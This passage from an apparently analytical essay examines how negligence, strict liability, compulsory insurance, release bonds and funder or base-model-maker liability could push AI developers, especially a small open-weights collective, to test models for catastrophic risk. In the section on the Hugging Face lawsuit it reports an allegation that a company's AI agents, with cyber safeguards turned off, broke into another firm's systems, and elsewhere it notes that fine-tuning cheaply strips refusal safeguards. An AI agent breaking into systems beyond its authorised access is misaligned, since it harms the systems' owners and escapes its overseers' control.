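Ramakrishnan argues that negligence gives developers better incentives than strict liability when a possible harm exceeds their assets. He imagines a developer with less than $1 trillion that can release a model in two ways. The safer way has a 1 per cent chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The other is more profitable but has a 1 per cent chance of causing $5 trillion. Under strict liability, either disaster would bankrupt the developer, so it has no reason to give up the extra profit. Under negligence, a developer that chose the safer way might persuade a jury that it had taken reasonable care, and would then owe nothing.

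How well this works depends on the developer's wealth. Suppose the riskier release would earn an extra $1 billion, and a court would excuse only the safer one. Under negligence, the safer release saves the developer 1 per cent of its assets, so it is worth choosing once those assets reach $100 billion. Under strict liability, they would have to reach $1.1 trillion, because the safer release would reduce the risk only to assets above the first trillion. Ramakrishnan is right that negligence produces the better choice for a developer whose assets fall between those two figures.

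For the collective with $200,000, the safer release saves only $2,000, so the collective would choose the riskier one for any benefit worth more than that, such as a slightly earlier launch.

In Ramakrishnan's second example, a developer with $5 billion could cause $200 billion in harm and can choose among three safety regimes. The last column below shows the cost of each regime plus the damages the developer would expect to pay under strict liability.

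| Safety regime | Cost | Chance of harm | Expected harm to victims | Developer's total expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4 billion | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $205 million |

Under strict liability, the developer chooses the basic regime. Under negligence, it would choose the advanced regime if that were enough to satisfy a court, because it would then spend $50 million and owe no damages.

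Ramakrishnan says that negligence also gives the developer a significant incentive to adopt the comprehensive regime, which is the best of the three for society, but on his figures the incentive is too weak. Compliance would cost $200 million, but a developer that kept the basic regime and risked losing in court would expect to bear only $60 million. If a court required the comprehensive regime, the developer would therefore keep the basic one, so a less demanding standard would produce a better result. The developer would need about $30 billion before the comprehensive regime became worthwhile, even if careless developers were liable for all the resulting harm.

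The collective would adopt none of these regimes, because the cheapest costs $10 million and it would expect to lose only $4,000 by taking no precautions. In a 2024 article, van der Merwe and colleagues, including Ramakrishnan, wrote that tort law cannot give a company a financial reason to take proper care against harms larger than its own value. As Ramakrishnan later argued, negligence law can partly provide that reason for companies with billions of dollars, but it does not help with developers who own almost nothing.

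### Punishing near misses

Weil accepts that ordinary damages lose their effect once a harm is too large for anyone to pay, and he proposes punitive damages for near misses. Suppose an AI system recruiting volunteers for a drug trial manipulates people into joining, and some suffer serious side effects. Under his proposal, a court would make the company pay for their injuries and also for the risk of a much larger disaster that the episode revealed.

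The method depends on how often such near misses occur. Weil calculates that if there were 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, punitive damages could address a catastrophe 1,000 times larger than the largest insurable harm, but only one ten times larger if there were ten.

Increasing an award that would already take all of a developer's assets gives it no further reason to test, but making such awards more frequent does. In the earlier worked example, suppose near misses are 50 times as likely as the $1 billion harm, so that testing cuts their chance from 50 per cent to 20 per cent. If every near miss led to an award that took all the developer's assets, testing would save it 30 per cent of those assets on average. Testing would then be worthwhile for a developer with about $1.7 million in assets, which many small companies and funded nonprofits have, compared with $83 million under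 ordinary strict liability.

Testing would save the collective $60,000, still far less than the $500,000 of effort it would require. Even if a near miss were certain and testing were sure to prevent it, the collective could save no more than the $200,000 it has. Punitive damages might persuade it to take cheaper precautions, such as spending a few weekends on basic safety tests. But they would add nothing after a near miss that did more than $200,000 of damage, because ordinary compensation would already take everything the collective has.

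Weil's plan also faces legal obstacles. US courts usually reserve punitive damages for malice or reckless indifference, and the Supreme Court said in 2003 that awards far above nine times the compensation would rarely be constitutional. The limit on size would constrain the plan more for large companies than for the collective. A near miss that did $20,000 of damage could still cost the collective its entire $200,000, with $20,000 in compensation and $180,000 in punitive damages.

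Weil recognises that his plan fails if near misses are rare. He adds that victims may be unable to enforce a judgment against a foreign developer with few local assets.

### Pressure that does not depend on the developer's assets

A negligence claim can also affect a developer by exposing how it tested its model and who decided to release it, which victims look into to prove carelessness. During discovery, the stage before trial when each side must hand over relevant documents, victims could read a collective's private messages and unpublished test results. Ramakrishnan cites research which found that reputational damage from litigation deters companies more than the money they might lose in court.

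A lawyer who works for a share of the damages has little reason to pay for investigating and suing a group that has only $200,000. The case would probably need either a public-interest organisation to fund it or a second defendant with more money. Discovery can also discourage developers from testing their models, because plaintiffs can use a record of dangerous results against them. Negligence law partly offsets this, since a jury can treat the failure to test as careless in itself.

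Named leaders may have more to lose than the group does. A person who makes a careless decision is generally liable for it even when acting for an organisation, although it is less clear whether ordinary members of an unincorporated group share that liability. If ten leaders each own $500,000 in savings and property, $5.2 million is at stake once the group's own funds are included. Testing would then reduce their combined expected loss under negligence law by $52,000, only about a tenth of what the testing costs. Even so, people who fear losing a home or a career in a well-paid industry may give the risk more weight than the expected loss suggests.

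The law limits what injured people can recover from some individual developers. The federal Volunteer Protection Act of 1997 limits the liability of a nonprofit's individual volunteers, but not of the nonprofit itself, and it does not cover paid staff or gross negligence. Some states also protect a family home from creditors. Personal liability also gives people a reason to release models under a pseudonym. It therefore puts the most pressure on developers who use their real names, who may already be the more careful ones.

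Negligence cases could also show the many groups that want to be careful what is expected of them. Courts treat a failure to follow an industry's safety standards as strong evidence of carelessness, according to van der Merwe and colleagues. If a court decided in a case against a large company that reasonable developers test a model's hacking ability before publishing its weights, insurers could make such tests a condition of cover, and hosting sites could refuse untested models. A collective that wanted a wide audience would then have a reason to run the tests even if it had no money to lose.

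Early rulings could be fairly modest. Choi suggests that AI experts could compile lists of the worst practices, as government agencies and others have begun to do in computer security. Such a list would be easier to agree on than a full code of good practice. Courts might still take a long time to build a useful standard, because most claims settle and the rest can take years to reach a final judgment.

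### The Hugging Face lawsuit

These difficulties are much smaller when the defendant is a wealthy company. On 29 September 2026, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a public-interest group, sued OpenAI in California after the company's AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. The group alleges that OpenAI had turned off the agents' cyber safeguards and given them tasks they could not solve as intended (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). In August, Axios reported that more than a dozen state attorneys general wanted OpenAI to preserve its documents about the incident.

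The group sued under California's Unfair Competition Law, which does not provide for damages, rather than for negligence. It asked for an injunction, a court order forbidding unauthorised access to other people's computers. The case may therefore do little to settle what reasonable care requires of an AI developer.

If Hugging Face brought its own claim for damages and won, OpenAI could pay. OpenAI also controls the agents, so it could obey an order to change how it runs them. The members of a collective could obey an order to stop distributing a model, but they could not withdraw copies that others had already downloaded.

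## The view that release should require insurance, assets or a bond

A court cannot recall a model's weights once they are published, and a group with $200,000 has little to fear from a claim for damages. Some researchers would therefore require developers to show that money is available to pay victims before they publish a hazardous model. A developer could do this by buying insurance, owning enough assets or handing over a deposit. Most countries already require drivers to have insurance for the same reason.

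The rule could also help victims who cannot find a developer that released its model anonymously. They could still find the insurance company, which would want to know whom it was insuring.

### Proposals modelled on nuclear power

Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023) proposed compulsory insurance for models that could help somebody start a pandemic, in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access*. They objected that the European Union's AI Act, then still a proposal, would probably place liability on the unknown person who removed a model's safeguards rather than on the developer who published the weights. Under their proposal, the developer would be liable for a foreseeable catastrophe to which its model contributed, whoever caused it, even if a thief or an employee had leaked the weights.

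Developers would have to insure against this liability, and the premium would depend on what the model could do in biology. A model with no feasible route to catastrophe would cost nothing to insure. Gopal and colleagues expect developers to hire outside evaluators voluntarily, because insurers will charge less when they are less uncertain about a model. Anyone who released a model without insurance would face severe criminal penalties. Lawmakers could also cap the liability, as the US Price-Anderson Act caps reactor owners' liability for nuclear accidents.

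The liability would begin only above a threshold of deaths or economic damage, which lawmakers might set as a fraction of the toll of Covid-19. The harm from sexual images made with open image models would fall far below that threshold. Gopal and colleagues also assumed that only a few well-funded organisations could train a large model. They estimated that renting the computers to train Llama 2 70B would cost $3 million to $6 million, while removing its safeguards by fine-tuning would cost $200. Strangers on a network have since shared the cost of training a large model, Covenant-72B.

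*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) borrowed more of the nuclear regime. Developers of the most capable models would be strictly liable for "critical AI occurrences", meaning events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. This liability would be exclusive, so victims could sue only the developer. It would also be capped, and developers would have to insure against it.

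Trout points out that a developer's own wealth already limits what it can pay. A liability cap far above that wealth, with insurance behind it, therefore increases the amount at stake, though a cap may seem to invite carelessness. For the collective with $200,000, a $100 million cap would be 500 times what it could pay itself. Trout also expects insurance to correct for optimism, because the developers who push ahead are likely to be those who most underestimate the danger, and the premium is based on the insurer's estimate instead of theirs. This applies to volunteers too. If twenty groups had similar models, the first to publish would probably be the one that thought publication safest.

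Exclusive liability is riskier when developers are poor. Trout recommends it because it reduces litigation and limits the total that insurers might have to pay. But if a collective released a model without the required insurance, exclusivity would stop its victims from suing a wealthier funder or cloud company. A legislature that adopted exclusive liability would need to restrict it to insured releases.

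### Requiring a minimum level of assets

The simplest rule would forbid developers with less than a set amount of assets from releasing a model. This would keep out those with the least to lose, but it would not make the remaining developers more careful, because they would have the same assets at stake as before. Shavell worked out in 2005 when such a rule is worth having.

Let g be a developer's own gain from a release, and E(g) the average gain among everyone who might make one. As before, h is the harm, and p(0) is the chance of harm when the developer takes no care. Shavell proved that some minimum asset requirement is worthwhile if and only if

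E(g) < p(0)h.

The condition comes from the case of developers with no assets. They have nothing to lose, so they all release their models and none of them takes care. If their average gain is smaller than the harm they can expect to cause, society does better by keeping them all out, even though some of their releases would have been worth making. In the worked example, the expected harm without care, p(0)h, is $10 million, so an asset requirement is worthwhile if the average gain is below that.

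However, g includes only the developer's own gain. This suits driving, one of Shavell's examples, but an open model can also benefit many strangers, and the comparison must include those benefits. If the typical release resembled the earlier one that was worth $20 million in total but only $1 million to its developer, a requirement would look worthwhile on private gain alone, because $1 million is less than $10 million. But society would lose a $10 million net gain by keeping out a developer with no assets. Supporters and opponents of open models could therefore accept Shavell's mathematics but disagree about the rule because they disagree about the size of the public benefits.

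Shavell also proved that the required amount should be less than the harm. Suppose the law lowered the requirement from the full $1 billion to $990 million. The newly admitted developers would have nearly the right incentives, so they would make very few bad releases, and society would gain all their good ones. In the worked example, a requirement of about $83 million would be enough to ensure that every permitted developer ran the tests. But a developer with exactly that much would expect a release to cost it only about $830,000, including the effort of testing, while the full cost to society would be $4.5 million, so some releases that did more harm than good would still go ahead.

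An asset rule is also easy to evade. A group could borrow the required sum, publish its model and repay the loan the next day. The law could require the group to keep the money for years, but if the group broke that rule, the model would already be public.

### What insurers can see

Compulsory insurance can make developers more careful as well as stop some of them from releasing models. Suppose the law required $100 million of cover for the example release. A fair premium, equal to the insurer's expected payout, would be $1 million without testing. Testing cuts the chance of harm to 0.4 per cent, so it would reduce the premium to $400,000. The developer would save $600,000, which is more than the $500,000 of effort that testing takes.

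Requiring insurance gives a developer a reason to test only if the policy is large enough. With $50 million of cover, testing would reduce the premium by only $300,000, which is less than testing would cost, so the developer would skip it. The cover has to exceed about $83 million, the same amount an uninsured developer would need in assets before strict liability led it to test. In effect, a developer with a policy takes as much care as one that owns the amount insured.

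Shavell proved that the best insurance requirement does better than the best asset requirement if insurers can observe care. A developer needs only enough money for the premium, so the insurance requirement prevents fewer good releases, and developers who do release have a stronger reason to be careful.

If insurers cannot tell how careful a developer is, requiring insurance may be worse than requiring assets. The premium would be the same whether or not the developer tested its model, and paying it would leave the developer with less to lose. Suppose a developer has $85 million. Under strict liability without insurance, testing saves it an expected $510,000, just enough to be worthwhile. If the law required its cover and remaining assets to total $1 billion, an insurer that expected no testing would charge about $9.2 million for $924 million of cover. The developer would have about $76 million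 left and would save only $455,000 by testing, so it would stop, raising the chance of harm from 0.4 to 1 per cent.

Even then, the premium would discourage releases of little value, because this developer would go ahead only if it gained at least $10 million. Insurance can therefore still work better than an asset requirement when precautions make little difference. In one of Shavell's examples, an activity has a 10 per cent chance of causing a harm of 100, whatever anyone does, and people gain either 5 or 15 from it. An asset requirement would have to be at least 50 to deter those who gain 5, but it would then also exclude poorer people who would gain 15. Compulsory cover of 100 costs 10, which deters everyone who gains 5 and lets those who gain 15 go ahead if they can pay the 10.

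Although a motor insurer cannot see how someone drives every day, a model insurer could test the exact file that the developer planned to publish. It could also fine-tune a copy to see how easily the safeguards could be removed, then set the premium for the model without them. It could not observe what recipients did with the model after release.

Insurers do not always use what they can observe about risks to reduce harm. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) reviewed cases where they had reduced harm and others where they had underpriced policies to win customers or encouraged box-ticking. Trout now favours a narrow requirement for catastrophic risks, under which one specialised insurer, ideally a mutual owned by its policyholders, would cover a few major developers. Companies could not satisfy the rule through a pure captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent.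 Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI insurance, though the company did not fund the research.

### A collective that cannot afford the premium

Testing could reduce the premium for $100 million of coverage to $400,000, but the collective has only $200,000 and still could not buy the policy. Insurance for the full $1 billion would cost at least $4 million.

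Shavell recognised that compulsory insurance can exclude people whose activities are worth more than the harm they risk. He thought this was less serious for companies, which can borrow against the money they expect to make. A group that gives its model away has no such income. To comply with an insurance requirement, it must abandon the release or find a sponsor.

Some groups could find a donor to pay the premium. Renting the machines that trained Covenant-72B would have cost between $1 million and $2 million, so a $400,000 premium would add 20 to 40 per cent to the cost of a similar run. A donor who could pay for the computing might pay for the insurance too, and would have good reason to insist on the tests, because leaving the model untested would add $600,000 to the bill. A hobbyist who had spent $200 on fine-tuning would be very unlikely to find anyone to pay the premium.

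Blocking an untested release prevents $10 million of expected harm but also loses whatever good the model would have done. A sponsored release could still do more harm than good, because the $100 million policy covers only a tenth of the possible harm. The sponsor and developer together would bear a cost of $900,000 for a tested release that costs society $4.5 million.

These requirements work only if developers obey them. The criminal penalties that Gopal and colleagues propose could deter a named person with no money, who could still go to prison, but they would do little to deter an anonymous uploader. Hosting sites could ask for proof of insurance before listing a model, but people could still share it over BitTorrent.

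### Release bonds

A release bond is money that a developer deposits before publishing a model and loses if the model causes specified harm. A regulator or an independent trustee could hold the deposit, so the developer could not spend it or return it to a lender after the release.

A $100 million bond would give a developer the same reason to test as $100 million of insurance priced according to the developer's care. Testing would reduce the expected loss from $1 million to $400,000. Because the developer would be risking its own money, nobody would need to observe the tests, and the bond would avoid the moral hazard that weakens insurance.

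The law would have to define when a developer forfeits its bond. If it required a final court judgment, victims would have to prove which model a criminal had used, often without logs. An expert panel could decide more quickly whether a model had probably contributed, but it might sometimes take a careful developer's bond for harm that another model caused.

Deciding when to return the bond is harder. A mining company can recover its bond after restoring the land, but a developer can never retrieve every copy of its weights. Suppose the risk in the worked example is spread evenly over ten years and the developer gets its bond back after two. The bond is then exposed to only a fifth of the risk, so testing saves the developer $120,000, which is less than the testing costs. The bond would have to be about $417 million to restore the incentive to test.

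Keeping the deposit forever would turn it into a fee. The developer would lose the money whether or not harm occurred, so it would gain nothing by testing the model. The trustee could preserve some incentive by paying the developer interest for as long as no harm occurred, but the developer still could not get the deposit back. A legislature might instead choose an end point, such as when several equally capable models had become available, although recipients could still misuse the original model after that.

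Each year, depositing $100 million also costs the developer the difference between what it pays to raise the money and what the deposit earns. If that difference is 5 per cent, the bond costs $5 million in its first year, more than the $4 million of harm that a tested release can be expected to cause over its whole life.

| Yearly cost as a share of the deposit | Cost over one year | Cost over ten years | Cost over thirty years |
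|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $2 million | $20 million | $60 million |
| 5% | $5 million | $50 million | $150 million |
| 8% | $8 million | $80 million | $240 million |

A developer could instead pay a surety company for a bond guaranteeing the money. If the bond became payable, the surety would pay and then try to recover the sum from the developer. A group with $200,000 could repay very little of $100 million, so the surety would probably demand security in advance or turn the group down.

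Bonds therefore suit rich developers better than poor ones. Most companies that could afford the deposit already have enough to lose that they have a reason to test their models, if victims can sue them. A bond would be most useful against a solvent developer that courts cannot easily reach, such as Moonshot AI, because the money would already be in the victims' country. But the developer would agree to pay only if it wanted something from that country, such as access to its customers.

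With a catastrophe bond, investors rather than the developer put up the money, and they lose it if a disaster happens. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* proposes such bonds for AI. Each developer would pay the investors a base rate plus a surcharge that depends on its safety practices. The surcharge gives the developer a reason to take care for as long as it keeps paying. A collective could stop paying once it had published its weights, so investors would need all its payments in advance.

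### Who would sell the insurance

Shavell's model assumes that developers can buy as much insurance as they need at a fair price. In practice, many American insurers are preparing to withdraw from AI risks. In July 2025, the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for the industry, published six forms on generative AI. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace, found 4,078 records of generative AI exclusions in insurers' filings with state regulators by the end of July 2026. Of these, 2,369 were in force.

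These are records of filings, and many customers may not yet have an exclusion in their own policy. A lawyer interviewed in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) said that insurers were still deciding how broad to make their exclusions. The broadest of the main forms removes cover for injury and property damage "arising out of" generative AI. A nonprofit lab with that form in its general liability policy could have no cover for claims about its own model.

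The lab's leaders could lose insurance cover too. The insurer Berkley has introduced an AI exclusion, which is labelled "absolute" according to the law firm Jones Day (2026). The trade publication Carrier Management (2026) reports that Berkley designed it for policies that include cover for directors and officers. It also quotes a lawyer who expects some insurers to charge extra for AI risks instead of excluding them.

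Insurers are already introducing policies that cover AI losses. *Cowbell launches standalone AI agent liability policy for SMEs* (Rosanes, 2026) describes one for small businesses whose AI agents cause losses that standard policies leave out. Some British insurers are also adding explicit AI cover, according to Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates*. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions, and found that policies expressly covered some losses, excluded others and left the rest unclear.

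Some of the new insurers depend on monitoring a customer's systems. A start-up called Harbor wants to monitor every AI agent a company runs, block bad actions and insure the remaining risk, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026). It could not do this for copies of an open-weight model on strangers' computers. AIUC puts a system through thousands of simulated attacks before insuring it, as Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage* explains. This method would be easier to apply to open-weight models, because an insurer could run similar tests before a model's release.

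The length of the policy would still be a problem. Businesses usually buy liability insurance a year at a time, and the insurer can raise the price or refuse to renew. A collective could buy one year of cover, publish its model and let the policy lapse while copies kept circulating. To prevent this, the law would have to require a single policy lasting many years, and the insurer would have to set the whole price before anyone had used the model.

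Insurance against the largest disasters may have to come from somewhere other than commercial insurers. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report from the research institute GovAI, estimates that insurers could offer AI policies worth billions of dollars by 2030 if the industry worked together. But it expects extreme risks, such as biological weapons, to need special arrangements, possibly government support or a mutual insurer owned by developers. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, recommends that Congress prepare a federal backstop like the one for nuclear accidents.

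Public money could make insurance available, but it could also weaken developers' incentive to test their models. Shavell points to research on how government deposit insurance encourages banks to make risky loans if its price ignores the risk. A government that insured every model at the same price would make a similar mistake. Without public support, though, there may be no insurer willing to sell the required policy. Compulsory insurance would then amount to a ban on open releases, including many worth making.

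### Models that no participant can copy

An insurer could keep monitoring a model if nobody ever received all of its weights. Pluralis Research, the company behind Pluralis-8B, is developing a network that strangers can join without any of them receiving the full weights. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026) describes splitting a model into consecutive stages and giving each participant only part of it. Users send their requests through the network, which can charge for access.

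Someone could still collect every stage of a split model by repeatedly leaving and rejoining under new names, so the network keeps changing the weights at the boundaries between stages. If one stage ends with a matrix of weights V and the next begins with a matrix U, the network picks a random invertible matrix T and replaces V with VT and U with T⁻¹U. The two changes cancel when the stages work together, since VTT⁻¹U = VU. But a copy of one stage no longer fits a copy of its neighbour made several changes later.

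In tests on two small language models, 10,000 such changes had almost no effect on the output when the system kept high-precision copies of the weights. Changing the weights every 30 seconds increased the model's response time by about 3 per cent. Long and colleagues also joined mismatched stages from a model of about one billion parameters and tried to repair it by further training. This took at least 60 per cent of the computing needed to train a model from scratch to the same standard.

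That is a strong barrier for a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars, but a weaker one for today's networks. If the same proportion held for Covenant-72B, rebuilding it would cost roughly $600,000 to $1.2 million. The method also relies on most participants being honest, and Long and colleagues tested it only in simulations on single machines.

If the method worked at full scale, an insurer could require the network to log requests, then change the premium when it saw new kinds of misuse. User fees could pay for the policy, which would help a collective with no other income. The network would have to include these powers in its design, because cancelling the insurance would not by itself stop the model. Long and colleagues warn that their method could also protect people who wanted to run a harmful service, since outsiders could not inspect or disable the weights. They suggest that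 a varied group of participants monitor the model together and publish measurements of its behaviour.

A collective that adopted this design would give up open release. Researchers could not download the model, study its weights or run it privately, and those are among the main reasons for publishing weights.

### A shared fund among frontier companies

Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, proposes that if a leading AI company causes a catastrophe and cannot pay for all the harm, the other leading companies should pay the rest. The idea comes from the associations that American states use to protect policyholders when an insurance company fails. Each company's share would depend on how risky it was, which a regulator might estimate from its computing power, the size of its models and its income from AI.

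Friedman expects the companies to watch one another more closely, because each would lose money from a rival's mistake. They might agree on common audits or share safety tools. The other companies could pay only after the responsible company had used up its own money, so that none would rely on its rivals to pay. Friedman would allow exceptions if bankruptcy would interrupt important safety work or pass valuable technology to somebody less careful.

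The proposal in Friedman's *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs* covers frontier companies, so a catastrophe caused by a small collective would not trigger payments. The paper leaves the question of membership to a longer paper. Making the collective a member would achieve little, because even a 0.1 per cent share of a $1 billion bill would be $1 million, five times what the collective owns.

A legislature could instead make the companies pay for harm caused by outsiders. In the worked example, the collective would lose its $200,000 and the companies would pay the other $999.8 million. Victims would recover everything, but under strict liability testing would still save the collective only $1,200. The companies could not raise the collective's contribution or expel it, because it would not be a member.

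The companies would, however, have a reason to do the testing themselves. Testing the collective's model would take $500,000 of effort and reduce their expected payments by about $6 million. They might offer free tests to any group that was about to publish a model. A volunteer lab that announced its plans could accept, but an anonymous network might give no warning, and the companies would have no power to delay its release.

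## The view that funders, compute suppliers and base-model makers should pay

A group with $200,000 usually depends on richer parties for what it needs. A foundation may pay its staff, a donor may lend it processors, or a company may have published the model it fine-tunes. Supporters of upstream liability would make these parties pay for harm that the group cannot pay for. That liability would give funders and suppliers a reason to turn careless groups away or insist on safety tests.

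### When it matters who is liable

Economists trace the theory behind this view to Ronald Coase, who showed that if people can bargain freely, it may not matter whom the law holds liable. Suppose a company owns a model, and a rich group wants permission to fine-tune it and publish the result. As in the earlier example, $500,000 of testing would cut the chance of $1 billion of harm from 1 to 0.4 per cent. If the group is liable, it runs the tests because they save it $6 million in expected damages. If the company is liable, it will charge at least $10 million for permission to publish an untested model but only $4 million for a tested one, so the group runs the tests to get the lower price.

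Bargaining over who bears the risk works only if both sides can pay and can make a contract. If a group with $200,000 is the only one liable, it will neither test its model nor pay anyone to share the risk. If a company whose permission the group needs is liable, that company can refuse permission until the group has tested the model. The law should therefore put liability on someone who can pay, and let that party pass on the cost or set conditions.

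A base-model maker usually doesn't negotiate with the people who download its open weights. They accept a standard licence at most, and the maker gains little by suing a penniless uploader who breaks the terms. It therefore has to protect itself before publication, either by making the model harder to misuse or by keeping the weights private.

### Makers of base models

Hay and Spier (2005), in *Manufacturer Liability for Harms Caused by Consumers to Others*, asked when a manufacturer should pay for harm that its customers do to other people, using guns as their main example. In their model, the manufacturer can make the product safer, customers can use it more carefully, and competition keeps the price equal to the manufacturer's costs. If customers can pay for all the harm they cause, the law should hold only them liable. They will then take care, pay extra for safer designs, and buy the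 product only if it is worth its full cost to society.

Hay and Spier recommend that the manufacturer cover the shortfall when customers cannot pay for the harm they cause. If the harm is d and the customer's assets are w, the customer pays min(d, w) and the manufacturer pays d − min(d, w). Customers still take too little care, but the manufacturer has a reason to choose a safe design, and the product's price rises to reflect the harm. *Principles for Product Liability with Application to AI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, defends a similar rule. People who misused a product would pay for small harms, and the seller would pay most of the cost of harms far beyond the misuser's wealth.

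The rule can backfire when harmless and harmful customers pay the same price. In one of Hay and Spier's examples, a product costs $10 to make. Out of every hundred customers, 99 do no harm and value the product at $12.99. The hundredth does $300 of harm, cannot pay for it, and values the product at $310.01. If only customers are liable, the price is $10 and everyone buys. If the manufacturer is liable for the harm that customers cannot pay for, it must add $3 to the price to cover the average harm. At $13 the harmless customers leave, so the price rises to $310 and only the harmful customer buys. The gain to society falls from about $296 to one cent.

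But if harmful customers are the first to leave when the price rises, making the manufacturer pay the shortfall always works better than holding only customers liable.

The maker of an open-weight model cannot raise the price without giving up open release. It can only decide whether to publish the model and how safe to make it, because everyone receives the same file. Suppose publishing a model is worth $5 million to the company and $20 million to harmless users, but there is a 1 per cent chance that a group with almost no assets will fine-tune it and cause $1 billion of harm. The company could halve that chance by spending $1 million to filter dangerous material out of the training data.

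| Share of the harm the company must pay | The company's best choice | Net gain to society |
|---|---|---|
| None | Publish without filtering | $15 million |
| Half | Filter the data, then publish | $19 million |
| All | Keep the weights private | $0 |

In this example, any share between 20 and 80 per cent would lead the company to filter the data and publish. A court would struggle to set the right share, because it would need to know how much the model was worth to the company. Hay and Spier give a similar warning about adjusting damages to suit a particular market.

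The example also assumes that fine-tuning cannot cheaply undo the company's precautions, but the earlier experiment on Llama 2 showed that it can undo refusal training. A liable company would therefore have more reason to filter its training data or withhold the weights than to train the model to refuse. Filtering would also make the model less useful to harmless users, since a biologist would receive the same less capable model as a potential criminal.

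### California's attempt to cover modified models

California nearly made companies responsible for modifications that other people made to their models. The bill SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024, would have barred a developer from releasing a "covered model", or a derivative of one, that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Covered models were those whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost over $100 million. Critical harm meant mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, according to the legal blog Inside Global Tech.

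The law firm Pillsbury explains that derivatives under the bill included exact copies, fine-tuned copies and copies combined with other software. Someone who fine-tuned a covered model became the developer of a new one only by using at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations that cost more than $10 million. A person who spent $200 on removing safeguards would have fallen far below that threshold, so the original company would have had to consider such changes before publishing the model. The bill would not have covered Covenant-72B, because its training took about a two-hundredth of the operations required for coverage.

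The state's attorney general would have enforced the bill, so it would not have given victims a new claim for damages. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting that it singled out models by their size and cost.

California's next law on frontier models, SB 53, passed in 2025 and relies mainly on disclosure. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, amendments limited the bill to developers with more than $100 million in annual revenue, which would leave out almost every collective. The developers it covers would have to disclose whether they could shut down a model under their control, but unlike SB 1047, the bill would not require them to keep that ability.

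Federal policy may rule out a state law like SB 1047. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to stop states from penalising AI developers for a third party's unlawful use of their products, according to PBS's *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations*. Proskauer's *White House AI Framework Stakes Out National Policy Position* (2026) compares this proposed shield to Section 230, the federal law that protects websites from being treated as the publishers of their users' posts. It is unclear whether "penalising" would include ordinary damages. If it does, the shield would block any state rule that made a base-model maker pay for harm done with a criminal's fine-tuned copy.

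### Funders who expect repayment

A funder can respond to liability by charging more, and this can make the developer less careful. Pitchford (1995), in *How Liable Should a Lender Be?*, studied a lender financing a firm that might be unable to pay for an accident. The lender can collect its extra charge only if no accident happens, because an accident bankrupts the firm. The charge therefore reduces what the owner keeps if there is no accident, so the owner has less to lose from one.

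Suppose a start-up will have $86 million after repaying its backer if its model causes no harm, and will lose all of it if the model does. As in the worked example, testing takes $500,000 of effort and cuts the chance of harm from 1 to 0.4 per cent. Testing therefore saves the start-up an expected $516,000, so it is worth doing. Now suppose the law makes the backer pay whatever the start-up cannot. Even a backer who expected the start-up to test would charge an extra $3.7 million to cover this risk. The start-up would then have only $82.3 million to lose, and testing would save it an expected $494,000, so it would skip the tests. Victims would recover everything, but the chance of harm would rise to 1 per cent.

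If the law capped the backer's liability at $250 million, the extra charge would be only about $1 million. Testing would save the start-up $510,000, so it would still test. After a disaster, victims could collect about $335 million, compared with $86 million if the backer owed nothing. Pitchford likewise found that partial liability was more efficient than full liability. A rule requiring owners to invest a minimum amount of their own money worked equally well. Shavell notes that an insurance premium can reduce care in the same way, as it did for the developer with $85 million in the previous section.

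The best level of liability also depends on what the funder can observe. In their 1994 working paper *Environmental Risks and Bank Liability*, Boyer and Laffont found that full liability works well if a bank can observe both a firm's profits and its precautions. If the bank cannot observe profits, full liability makes it lend too little. If it cannot observe precautions, full liability stops too many projects and still leaves some firms careless. Partial liability can sometimes solve this problem, but in other cases the share needed to make the firm careful is so large that the bank will not lend unless the government also subsidises the project.

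A funder can check safety testing more easily than many precautions in a factory, by asking for the results or testing the model itself before making the final payment. A fairly high level of liability is therefore more reasonable for AI funders than Pitchford's model suggests. In a reply to critics, Pitchford (2001) also accepted that a lender's wealth and bargaining power reduce the harmful effect he had found.

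Evidence from American factories supports the case for making lenders liable. A 1990 appeals court decision exposed secured lenders in Alabama, Florida and Georgia to clean-up costs if they could influence how a borrower handled its waste. A federal law removed that test in 1996. *Fresh Start or Fresh Water* (Bellon, 2021) compared factories in those states with factories elsewhere. After the 1996 law, pollution from factories in the three states rose by 13.7 per cent relative to the others, and they were 17.5 per cent more likely to break environmental rules. This is the opposite of what Pitchford's model predicted. The effect on pollution was stronger for firms close to bankruptcy.

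The later version of *Fresh Start or Fresh Water* (2026) found that the affected firms cut their investment in pollution control by 14.7 per cent. Lenders who faced more liability charged more, and may have used shorter loans to monitor borrowers more closely. A bank can inspect a factory every year and refuse to renew its loan, but a funder loses its influence over a model once the weights are public. The results are therefore more relevant to funders who pay in stages than to those who pay everything upfront.

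### Paying victims before secured lenders

Another reform would let victims claim the developer's assets before its lenders can, without making funders liable. Under US bankruptcy law, a secured lender usually has first claim on the asset that secures the loan. Che and Spier (2005), in *Strategic Judgment Proofing*, describe how New York taxi owners used this rule in the 1990s. A taxi permit was worth about $275,000, but many owners had borrowed so much against their permits that accident victims could collect very little. One man who was permanently disabled in an accident won $3.2 million in court but settled for $132,000.

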